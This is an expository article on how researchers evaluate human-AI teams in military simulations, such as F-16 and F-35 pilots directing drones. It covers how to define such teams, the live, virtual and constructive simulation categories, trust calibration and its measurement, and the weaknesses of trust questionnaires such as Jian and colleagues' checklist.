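# Measuring trust and joint decision-making in simulated human-AI teams

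## Human-AI teams and the simulations that test them

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system that share a goal and depend on each other's work. Researchers study such teams largely in simulations, including flight simulators, game-like missions, and training ranges where real aircraft face simulated enemies. In these settings, researchers can make the AI fail on purpose and observe how people respond.

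Scielzo and Lin (2025) ran one such exercise in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. A pilot in an F-16 simulator uses a tablet mounted in the cockpit to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. The tablet lists five contacts, each either a real target or a decoy. Each contact has a score from 0 to 100% that combines the drones' sensor readings, and a score above 80% counts as a recommendation to attack. The pilot can follow the recommendation, reject it, or open the individual drones' readings to check the score. An experimenter at a separate station controls whether each contact's score will be right. After the pilot acts, a report on the tablet shows whether the contact was a real target or a decoy.

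Researchers can ask whether the pilot trusted the scores as much as they deserved, whether the pilot and the aircraft gave each other the information they needed in time to use it, and whether together they made good decisions about the five contacts. A team can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a pilot who distrusts an accurate score and checks every reading may classify all five contacts correctly but exceed the mission's fifteen-minute limit.

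### What makes it a team

Besides the shared goal, most definitions require interdependence and some autonomy on the AI's side. Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation*, take both conditions from earlier research on team performance. They also sketch a mission rehearsal that shows both, though they do not report having run it. A swarm of drones searches for a wanted man while human analysts work out where he might be. One drone detects what may be clothing at the mouth of a cave and asks an analyst to look. If the analyst confirms it, the drone keeps searching there; otherwise, the swarm moves to the next location. The drone and the analyst are interdependent because the drone cannot confirm what the object is and the analyst cannot get to the cave. The drone also has some autonomy, since it picked out the object and asked about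 it without being ordered to.

A human and an AI are not a team if any one of these conditions is missing. A camera drone that a person steers by joystick has no autonomy. A drone that searches alone and delivers its pictures afterwards has plenty of autonomy but no interdependence with its user. An AI opponent in a training game acts on its own and responds to the player's every move, but does not share the player's goal.

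How much autonomy an AI needs to count as a teammate is a matter of judgement. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments with real participants and included only those in which people worked with "relatively autonomous agents" toward a shared goal, excluding studies of people who just used an AI-supported tool. They kept 133 papers from about 6,000 search results, after also screening by method and place of publication. Holland and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They separate four kinds of interaction: people using machines as tools, people getting help from AI, people and machines working as a coordinated team in which the machine stays in a supporting role, and human-AI teaming proper, in which the AI is a "near-peer" that shares responsibility and the authority to decide. The F-16 exercise would probably not qualify as human-AI teaming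 by this standard, since the pilot alone decides what to attack. A wider definition that includes AIs that only advise fits the existing experiments much better.

### Teammate or tool

These definitions reflect a dispute about whether "teammate" is a useful word for an AI. Loper and Sitterle (2023) describe two approaches in *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics*. Many researchers treat the arrangement as if it were a human team and study trust between members, social intelligence, and a shared understanding of the situation, all long-standing topics in research on human teams. Others avoid the word "team", speak of "human-AI interaction", and ask how to divide the tasks so that the skills of the person and the machine complement each other. This second group typically treats the AI as a tool.

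Research on human-AI teams has good reason to borrow from research on human teams, because psychologists have spent decades finding out how to train crews and measure their coordination. Wang and colleagues think the field has borrowed too little, and they build their own framework on a theory of how human teams develop. Pilots also compare AI teammates with human ones, though without drawing on theory. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports a US Navy instructor's view that aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones.

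The argument against comparing human-AI teams with human teams is that it can set the wrong standard. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee advising the US military concluded that the two are "fundamentally different". It wrote that AI members "simply do not understand teamwork-related concepts", and that people tend to expect an autonomous teammate to be at least as good as a human one, which it could not be. The remark about understanding may be out of date, because language models have since become far better at conversation. The concern about expectations holds up better, because pilots who trust a drone as much as a human wingman trust it too much if the drone is worse.

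*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey that asked military specialists what an autonomous teammate in a research testbed should be like. One respondent wanted it to "behave as much like a human teammate as possible". Another wanted it to do basic things first, such as combining sensor data, assigning tasks and reporting status. These two answers don't show how common either view is, but they would lead a laboratory to build quite different exercises.

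Whether researchers treat the AI as a teammate or a tool also determines what they measure. Suppose the pilot in the F-16 simulator opens one drone's readings before attacking. A researcher who sees this as one teammate checking another's work will want to know whether the drone should have offered the readings unasked, whether pilot and drone had the same picture of the situation, and how dependable the pilot felt the drone to be. If the researcher sees an operator checking an instrument, they will count how often the check changed the decision and measure whether pilot and score together did better than either alone. Neither researcher can recover the other's data afterwards. For instance, if nobody recorded what the pilot thought before the score appeared, it is very hard to tell whether the score helped.

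Loper and Sitterle take a position between the two camps. They consider a human and an AI a team if someone deliberately built the AI to cooperate with people so that the two can do more together than either could alone. They don't attribute feelings or a human grasp of context to the AI. One advantage of this definition is that a team that performs worse than its human member alone still counts as a team, because its designers intended it to do better, whereas a definition based on results would exclude such failures from the data.

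### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military trainers sort simulations by whether the people in them are real and whether the equipment is. The scheme goes back to a 1991 paper by General Paul Gorman. In the passage that Loper and Sitterle quote, Gorman argued that most military training would benefit from simulated combat in any of three forms, "Constructive, Virtual and Subsistent", and that ideally trainers would use all three interactively. "Subsistent" later became "live". A Defense Science Board task force that included Gorman settled the three labels in 1992 and declared that "everything is simulation except combat". The two-by-two grid that people now use to explain the scheme dates from a 2013 conference tutorial.

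In a live simulation, real people use real equipment on a pretend mission. In 2026 the US Air Force flew its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to accompany crewed fighters, in a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the drones flew among crewed aircraft and through simulated scenarios.

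In virtual simulation, the people are real and the equipment is simulated. *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a case much like the F-16 exercise. F-35 pilots each directed several drones by tablet in the Navy's Joint Simulation Environment, a building full of cockpit simulators in Maryland. Miller (2015) traces networked simulators to SIMNET, a programme sponsored from 1983 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

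In constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. SIMNET also provides an early example of this. Its larger exercises needed more vehicles to make the battlefield realistic, and from 1988 software controlled some of the forces, using a fixed set of responses to a fixed set of inputs.

The fourth square in the grid is simulated people operating real equipment. Nobody had an example of it in 1991, and it still has no official name, though some call it "autonomy". One example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that, according to TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*, has flown a dogfight under AI control against another F-16 in the air. Loper and Sitterle's example, which Holland and colleagues repeat, is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trial, in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot. That contest does not fit because both jets were simulated.

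Real exercises often combine categories from the grid, as Gorman hoped they would. *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones Is Transforming The Way Fighter Pilots Train* (Hunter, 2022) describes flights against a mix of physically present and virtual opponents. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Airforce Technology) covers a 2026 demonstration in which a pilot in a real F-35 on the ground commanded a real drone in flight for 3.5 hours. Strictly, this counts as live simulation, but the pilot faced none of the risks of flying, and trust is usually taken to involve having something to lose. The grid records only whether the equipment is real, which is a separate matter from whether the stakes are real.

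### Adding the AI as a third actor

Loper and Sitterle added a third dimension to the grid so that it could represent an AI working beside a person, as an actor separate from people and conventional systems. They considered using the autonomy square but rejected it because the interactions in a human-AI team are too complex for it. In that square, the autonomous system takes over a person's role, while in a team both are present. Each kind of simulation has a code (P, S, A), for people, conventional system and AI, in which 1 means real, 0 means simulated, and 10 (binary for two) means not present.

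| Kind of simulation | People | Equipment | Without adaptive AI | With adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | real | real | (1, 1, 10) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Virtual | real | simulated | (1, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Constructive | simulated | simulated | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Autonomy | simulated | real | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 1) |

The third place in the code covers only AI that adapts or keeps learning. Loper and Sitterle classify AI whose parameters are fixed after training as a conventional system, arguing that it is brittle in the same way as other automated machinery. This makes the code hard to apply without details of a system's software. In another 2026 test, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a drone, whose onboard software turned them into manoeuvres. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force gave no details of that software,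 so a reader cannot tell whether the test was (1, 1, 1) or (1, 1, 10).

The last place in the code never holds a 0. There is no "simulated AI" in the scheme, and Loper and Sitterle give two reasons for leaving it out. A simplified model of an AI would probably not perform as the true algorithms do. And there is little need for one: an aircraft will not fit in a laboratory, so somebody has to model it, but an AI is software and the evaluator can run a copy. (An AI that learned from simulated data still counts as real, provided it is the same software that will go into service.)

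This is persuasive if the aim is to find out how a particular AI will do with its users, but it is too strict for research on trust. In the F-16 exercise the experimenter set the accuracy of the scores by hand, which amounts to a simulated AI, the 0 that the scheme excludes. Scielzo and Lin had good reason to do it. To learn whether trust follows trustworthiness, an experimenter has to vary only trustworthiness. That is hard with real software, because the experimenter can't control when it makes mistakes, and it may make none in fifteen minutes. The National Academies' committee likewise wanted teams to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI. Such an experiment shows how people respond to an AI of a given accuracy, but not how accurate any actual product is. Copying also has a limit when the AI keeps learning, because the copy preserves its behaviour on one day and, as Loper and Sitterle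 themselves point out, the behaviour may differ later.

### What an evaluator can control and observe

Virtual simulation gives an evaluator of human-AI teams the most control for the least loss. The evaluator writes the mission, so the ground truth (the correct answer for every contact) is known from the start, and can repeat the same mission with the AI right in one run and wrong in the next. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force study in which researchers chose in advance which scenarios would contain a faulty drone. The evaluator can also log every touch of the tablet and stage events that pilots would rarely meet in the air. Pilots can fly more sorties in a week in the Joint Simulation Environment than in a year on open-air ranges, according to the Navy's account of its F-35 event in Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35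 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*. The Navy is describing its own facility, but it is easy to believe that simulation allows more sorties.

On a live range the evaluator gives up much of this control in return for real radios, real weather and real aircraft that can collide. Observation is also harder. *Engagement Simulation*, an older article on Army field training, describes a trainer trying to watch a large number of soldiers who were spread over a wide area and trying to stay hidden. Each soldier saw only part of what happened, so asking them afterwards did not produce a complete account. Instruments now record much of what that trainer missed, but they record positions and messages more readily than attitudes. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote an officer of the unit that prepares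 the new drones for service, who expected live exercises to produce "intangibles like trust". To measure these, an evaluator would have to ask the pilots or log when they overrule the drone.

Constructive simulation gives an evaluator almost complete control. It can run faster than real time, so the evaluator can repeat a mission many times with different numbers of drones or different rules for dividing the work. But every simulated person follows a model that somebody wrote, and any trust they show is an assumption of that model. The simulation can suggest which team arrangements are worth testing with people. The autonomy square has a similar gap, because an AI flies a real jet with no human partner. The evaluator learns how well the AI performs but not how much a pilot would trust it, and judging whether trust is calibrated requires both.

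Mixed exercises let an evaluator put real crews among more aircraft than anyone could afford to fly, but they also introduce new sources of error. Loper and Sitterle list clocks that drift apart, map coordinates that do not line up, and models that perform differently from the machines they represent. Holland and colleagues add that participants may struggle to tell live, virtual and constructive entities apart and lose track of the situation as a result. When a pilot misjudges where a drone is, the evaluator has to rule out the simulation as the cause before blaming the team.

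## What it means for trust to be calibrated

If a pilot attacks a decoy on an AI's recommendation and an evaluator has ruled out the simulation as the cause, the pilot may have trusted the AI too much, trusted it the right amount and been unlucky, or distrusted it but had no time to check. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by distinguishing trust, trustworthiness, confidence and reliance, which people tend to treat as the same thing in everyday speech.

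### Trust, trustworthiness, confidence and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) reviews research on trust between people and applies it to machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and could harm her. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, following a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Some earlier researchers had defined trust as a willingness to put oneself at risk, or even as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See reject both definitions because a researcher who counts reliance as trust can no longer identify other causes of reliance.

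Reliance without trust is easy to produce in a simulator. A pilot who thinks the scores on her tablet are poor, but has five contacts to classify and two minutes left, will probably accept some of the scores unchecked. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* and warn that participants who hand more work to an automated aid may simply want less to do. People can also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but don't have time to engage it. Inferring trust from a log of button presses would give the wrong answer for both the pilot and these operators.

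An AI's trustworthiness depends on the AI and the conditions it works in, not on what anyone thinks of it. Lee and See give one example of people trusting automation too much and one of people trusting it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

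"Confidence" is the most ambiguous of these words. It can mean a person's confidence in her own ability. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to take manual control, while those who doubt themselves are more inclined to rely on the automation. People's comparisons of their own ability with the automation's can be badly biased. In one experiment Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

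Confidence can also mean a number that the AI displays, like the scores in the F-16 exercise. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) found that even this use is ambiguous. One group of researchers used "confidence" for how well the AI had performed in the past, and another used it for how closely the current case matched the AI's training data. Displayed scores are well calibrated if, for example, 85% of the contacts with a score of 85% are real targets, but the pilot's trust in those scores may still be far too high or too low.

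### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The idea of calibrating trust goes back to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must learn to "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the automation's capability along one axis and the person's trust along the other. Points on the diagonal represent calibrated trust. Points above it represent overtrust, which may lead people to use automation where it fails, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead them to give up useful help.

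Calibration in this sense concerns the level of trust. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity, because a person can have the right level overall and still go wrong in particular cases. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to how good it is, rather than having one level of trust for the whole system. High temporal specificity means that trust follows capability from moment to moment, including drops that the person should expect from a change in conditions. If temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only long-term changes.

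An invented example shows why the average is not enough. Suppose two F-16 pilots each classify 40 contacts, half in clear conditions and half while the enemy jams the drones' sensors. The scores are right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 55% of the time under jamming. Without the scores, each pilot would be right 70% of the time in both conditions. Each pilot knows her own accuracy and follows the scores whenever she expects them to be more accurate than her own judgement.

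| | Clear | Jammed | Average | Accepts the scores | Expected number right, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy of the scores | 95% | 55% | 75% | | |
| Pilot A's estimate | 77% | 73% | 75% | always | 30 |
| Pilot B's estimate | 75% | 35% | 55% | only in clear conditions | 33 |

Pilot A's average estimate is exactly right, but her resolution is poor because her estimate falls by only 4 points under jamming, while the scores' accuracy falls by 40. She therefore accepts jammed scores that are less accurate than her own judgement. Pilot B underestimates the scores' accuracy by 20 points in both conditions, so her estimate also falls by 40. She does as well as a pilot who knew the true figures. An error in trust lowers the team's performance only if it makes the person misjudge whether the AI is more accurate than they are.

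An evaluator can't see resolution in a single rating. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) illustrates how two people can have the same trust at one moment and adjust it quite differently after the next success or failure. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changes relatively little. Trusting people don't necessarily have poor resolution. In one experiment Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust.

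### Why a trust rating cannot be compared with an accuracy

The example above expressed each pilot's trust as a percentage, but participants in real experiments usually rate their trust on a questionnaire, for instance from 1 to 5. Suppose a pilot's average rating is 4 and the scores are 80% accurate. On a scale that starts at 1, a rating of 4 is three quarters of the way up, not four fifths. More importantly, the rating records how strongly she agrees with statements such as "the system is dependable", and a 4 doesn't stand for any particular success rate. A second pilot with the same opinion of the scores might choose 3. Without a common unit for trust and accuracy, an evaluator can't place either pilot on Lee and See's graph or say whether her trust is too high.

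One solution is to ask users to estimate the AI's success rate, such as how many of the next 20 contacts it will score correctly. Subtracting the true figure from the estimate gives the size and direction of the error. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) takes this approach. It evaluates the sensitivity and calibration of users' estimates of a decision-support system's reliability as their exposure to the system and the noticeability of its errors vary.

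The drawback is that an estimate is a belief, and Lee and See treat beliefs as a basis for trust, not as trust itself. A pilot may put the scores' reliability at 90% and still be unwilling to risk her aircraft on them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

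Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the ratings in their own units, vary the AI's reliability, and test whether the ratings change with it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most commonly compared trust in a highly reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. They consider this a significant limitation because the result is only relative. If people give a 90% reliable system an average trust rating of 4.2 and a 60% reliable system 3.1, they can evidently tell the two apart, but they may still overtrust both.

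In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) used a measure closer to resolution. They call it trust sensitivity, and it measures how much a user's trust changes as actual reliability changes. They acknowledge that a very sensitive user may be overreacting. So a test of whether trust follows reliability can show that a user notices changes, but it can't show by itself that her trust is at the right level.

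In 18 of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, researchers compared participants' behaviour with ideal behaviour instead. In one of these experiments, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could define how many images they should delegate. This comparison has a common unit, but it measures reliance rather than trust, so the distrustful pilot with two minutes left would again appear trusting.

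*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui et al., 2025) aims to put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales within one game. A player and a robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces from a conveyor belt. The player sets Otto's share of the work, from 0 to 100%, and the game pauses every 20 pieces for her to report how much she trusts Otto. Depending on the round, Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The paper describes the design but gives no results yet.

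Measuring trust and capability on a common scale would help, but trust that equals Otto's capability isn't necessarily ideal. The game first adjusts the belt's speed until the player can sort 80% of the pieces alone, so she may need help with only about a fifth of the work, whether Otto's capability is 50% or 80%.

### Luck, priorities and teams

Suppose a pilot accepts a score because the tablet looks modern, and the contact turns out to be a real target. Her reliance was appropriate judged by the outcome, because the AI was right. Whether her trust was calibrated depends on how strictly one reads the definition. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls trust "warranted" when it is calibrated with trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives a causal version, in which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes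 it.

Under the causal version, the pilot's trust is unwarranted even if its level happens to be right, because she would have trusted a worse AI on the same tablet just as much. Wischnewski and colleagues likewise say that a system's reputation and human-like appearance raise trust without making the system more reliable. The causal version is more useful to evaluators because they can test it by changing the reliability of the scores while keeping the tablet the same, though a single lucky acceptance isn't enough evidence.

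A pilot whose trust is well calibrated can also be unlucky and accept a wrong output, which makes her overreliant on the AI in that instance. Cancro and colleagues point out that knowing an AI was right 99% of the time in testing does not help a person decide whether the current case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong. They define trust calibration as a decision about each recommendation, which is much more demanding than matching trust to overall accuracy because the person needs some sign of which recommendations are wrong.

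An AI may also be good at its task but serve the wrong priority. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distances, but distance was not the most important factor in choosing a path.

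Lee and See's account partly covers this case. They base trust on what the automation does (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explains that purpose fills the role that benevolence has in research on trust between people. A machine has no goodwill, so the user judges the designer's intentions instead.

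If the drones in the F-16 simulator were built to destroy as many targets as possible, but the pilot's orders are to bring all four drones home, she might rightly trust them to identify targets but not to choose which to attack first. To judge how trustworthy the drones are, the evaluator has to write down the task and its priorities before the first run. Otherwise, a pilot who gives accurate drones a low trust rating will seem to undertrust them, when in fact she has noticed that they were built for a different mission.

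Trust in a team can differ from trust in its members. Suppose three of the four drones are right 90% of the time and one is right 50% of the time. A pilot who expects every drone to be right 80% of the time has the correct average but is wrong about each drone. Her error matters if she opens one drone's readings or sends one ahead alone, but it does no harm if she uses only the combined score, which has its own accuracy.

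People can lose trust in one member of such a group without losing trust in the others. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently, but they add that how well operators separate the controllers depends on the information they get. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) distinguishes "local" trust in a robot's particular functions from "global" trust in the robot, and argues that people also need global trust to judge how far to trust the robot in new scenarios. If a questionnaire asks only about "the system", each participant has to decide whether to rate one member, one function or the whole.

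In a team with several people, "meta trust" also matters. Lee and See use this term for one person's trust that another person trusts the automation appropriately. A flight leader whose wingman passes on a drone's report has to judge both the drone and the wingman's opinion of it. In 2004 Lee and See wrote that research had not yet considered how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation.

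### From calibrated trust to good performance

Researchers value calibration mainly because they expect it to improve performance. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) gives the usual reasoning. Trust influences reliance, too much trust leads people to use automation where it is unsuited, and too little leads them to forgo a reliable system, at a cost in efficiency. Lee and See go further and claim that appropriate trust can make a person and a machine perform better together than either would alone. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

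1. The AI has a definite level of trustworthiness for the person's trust to match.
2. A person whose trust matches it will rely on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.
3. Relying on the AI in this way leads to better decisions than the person or the AI would make alone.
4. Better decisions about whether to accept the AI's outputs make the team perform better.

The most obvious objections are to the step from trust to reliance. People's reliance can differ from their trust when they are busy, short of time or wrong about their own ability. A pilot who knew exactly how accurate the scores were, but thought her own accuracy under jamming was 50% instead of 70%, would still accept the jammed scores. Lee and See also describe experiments in which people with other tasks missed many failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it detected almost all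 of them. They attribute the difference to overtrust, but people with too much to do might miss failures however much they trusted the automation.

Some researchers make good reliance part of the definition of calibrated trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as a state reflected in the absence of both misuse and disuse. Under such a definition, no experiment can test whether calibrated trust leads to good reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and note that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

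A better reply is to weaken the premise, because Lee and See themselves write that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. The defensible claim is that calibrated trust makes appropriate reliance more likely when workload, time and self-confidence stay the same, and only if that trust also has good resolution and specificity.

Even this weaker claim has limited support. Merritt and colleagues tested users with an aid that was 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% reliable in successive blocks, and found that calibration was barely associated with task performance or with detecting the aid's failures. The range of reliability may partly explain this. If following the aid was the better choice even at 80%, users gained little by noticing that it had reached 95%.

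Appropriate reliance beats both the person and the AI only under certain conditions. In the jamming example, the team gets 33 contacts right, against 30 for the scores alone and 28 for the pilot alone, because the pilot is better than the scores in one condition and can tell when that condition holds. If the scores were 75% accurate everywhere and nothing indicated which ones were wrong, a perfectly calibrated pilot would accept them all and get 30 right, the same as the AI alone. Calibration would still keep the team from doing worse than its better member, which is useful but much less than Lee and See claim.

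The practical way to calibrate trust is to give people better information about when the AI is likely to be right. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) gave operators a decision aid and described its accuracy in different ways. Some operators learned its hit and correct rejection rates, which are the shares of real threats and of harmless cases that the aid classifies correctly. Others learned its predictive values, which are the chances that a given alarm or all-clear is right, or a single overall likelihood. Operators who learned the predictive values or the overall likelihood relied on the aid more appropriately and scored higher. An operator needs predictive values because she sees the alarm and wants to know whether there is a threat. Reliance and scores improved together, which supports the later steps of the argument, but the experiment does not establish that better-calibrated trust was the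 cause.

Benk and Sokol object to the first and last premises. They distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the possible states and consequences are known, from "large-world" problems, in which people can't list them all or may not know their own goals. In a large-world problem, nobody can say which of the AI's outputs were correct, so trust has nothing definite to match. The AI may also change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging the AI.

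Accepting or rejecting advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or asked someone more experienced. An experiment that records only whether she followed the recommendation cannot show that she should have turned back. Benk and Sokol argue that many researchers unwittingly turn large-world problems into small-world ones to make their methods work.

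McGrath and colleagues give a different reason for doubting that performance depends only on accepting and rejecting outputs. They argue that trust in a human-AI team also has to support a lasting working relationship. In human teams, trust reduces the need for time-consuming monitoring and provides a basis for communication. Trust therefore matters more to performance than the argument implies, but a score for accepted and rejected outputs will miss much of the benefit.

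Benk and Sokol consider the reply that their objection could be met by defining reliance more rigorously, using statistical decision theory. They answer that this works only when the decision problem is already settled and everyone knows how much each outcome is worth. They also concede that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

That concession covers much of what happens in a simulator, where the evaluator knows which contacts are decoys. Large-world problems also contain small-world ones. A contact either is or isn't a decoy, however the mission turns out, and a pilot who misjudges how often the scores are right will plan worse whatever her goals are.

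So the objection limits where calibration is the right target, and the paper's title is broader than its argument supports. The objection is strongest when the mission changes halfway through. If new orders arrive while the pilot is working through her five contacts, she has to decide whether classifying them is still worth doing. To assess how well she handles that, an evaluator has to record whether she chose to attack, wait, ask for help or withdraw, as well as which scores she accepted.

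## Measuring trust with ratings and body signals

A log of a pilot's actions cannot show how much she trusts the AI, so an evaluator has to ask her or look for signs of trust in her gaze, heartbeat, skin or brain activity. Most researchers ask the pilot, usually with a questionnaire at the end of a mission.

### The main questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) proposed a checklist of 12 statements that has become the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and then average all twelve.

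Other questionnaires divide trust up differently or use another unit.

| Questionnaire | Items | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | How far statements of trust and distrust apply, from 1 to 7 |
| Muir and Moray | 6 | The system's competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and reliability, and their faith that it will cope in future, from 0 to 100 |
| Schaefer | 12, in the F-16 experiment | What percentage of the time the system is dependable, responsive, consistent and so on |
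| Wojton and colleagues | 9 | How well they understand the system, and how well it performs |
| Malle and Ullman | 16 | Their trust in the system's performance, and their trust in its morals |

Schaefer's percentages partly solve the problem of comparing trust with accuracy, since an evaluator can check a pilot's estimate of the system's reliability against the true figure. But the pilot also estimates how often the system is responsive or consistent, and the average of all these percentages has no true value to compare it with. Scielzo and Lin used this questionnaire in their F-16 experiment, found that the positively worded items largely duplicated one another, and merged them into one statistical score that was no longer a percentage.

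The last two questionnaires in the table are useful when a single trust score would hide differences in how a person judges a system. A pilot may find that the drones' scores work well without knowing how the drones produce them. She may also believe that a drone identifies targets accurately but doubt that it would hold its fire near civilians. The checklist averages her answers about reliability and integrity together.

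Researchers often give another set of questionnaires before the first mission to measure how willing a person is to trust machines in general. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who gives a machine a high rating trusts that machine in particular or would rate any machine highly. On one of these questionnaires, Scielzo and Lin's pilots scored 3.96 out of 5 on average and their novices 3.58. The pilots were also about 17 years older, so the difference may be due to age rather than flying experience.

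### What the checklist measures

Jian and colleagues wanted to base their checklist on data instead of a theory of trust. They first had seven graduate students in English and linguistics judge whether 138 words were related to trust. After dropping some words and adding others, the researchers asked 120 people how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people rated how similar the words were in every pair drawn from 30 of the most relevant words, 435 pairs in all. Ten of them rated the pairs for trust in machines, ten for trust between people, and ten for trust in general. Jian and colleagues then grouped similar words and derived the checklist's 12 statements from the groups.

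Expert reviewers for a George Mason University database of scales criticised this procedure. They found no account of how the words became statements, could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements, and noted the lack of any test of validity. They also suspected that the groups matched the ratings for trust between people. The diagrams in the 1998 report support this suspicion, at least for the first three statements. For example, "betray" is grouped with "cheat" and "phony", as it was when people rated trust between humans, but when they rated trust in machines it was closer to "mistrust" and "distrust". This probably matters little for the checklist as a whole, because the ratings for humans and for machines put the words in a similar order (a correlation of 0.89).

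The statement about being familiar with the system is harder to defend. The first judges rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. Although the 120 later raters put it among the five words closest to trust in machines, a pilot can be familiar with a system she has learned not to trust, and her familiarity will still raise her trust score.

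It is also unclear whether the checklist measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust because, when people rated words, the ones they associated with trust were the ones they dissociated from distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for machines). But when soldiers used the checklist to rate real software, their answers to the trust statements were unrelated to their answers to the distrust statements, so *Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) calculated two scores per soldier. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two groups of answers in a much larger sample, but these may simply reflect positive and negative wording, and the study averaged all 12 answers into one score. Trust scores from different experiments can therefore be different quantities.

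The same 2025 study contains the best evidence for the checklist. In each of two experiments, 270 people read a short description of an AI, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The AI performed well or badly in the first experiment, and behaved with more or less integrity in the second. People's scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better AI, a very large difference, and predicted whether they said they would use the AI. However, nobody in these experiments used an AI, and the descriptions differed a great deal. Comparing a better system with a worse one also can't show whether a particular score is too high.

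Scores may run too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the original checklist for bias in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019) and found it skewed toward positive ratings. An evaluator comparing two versions of an AI can mostly ignore this, since the skew affects both, but it is a serious problem for anyone concluding from an average of 5 that pilots trust an AI a lot.

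### One score for a whole mission

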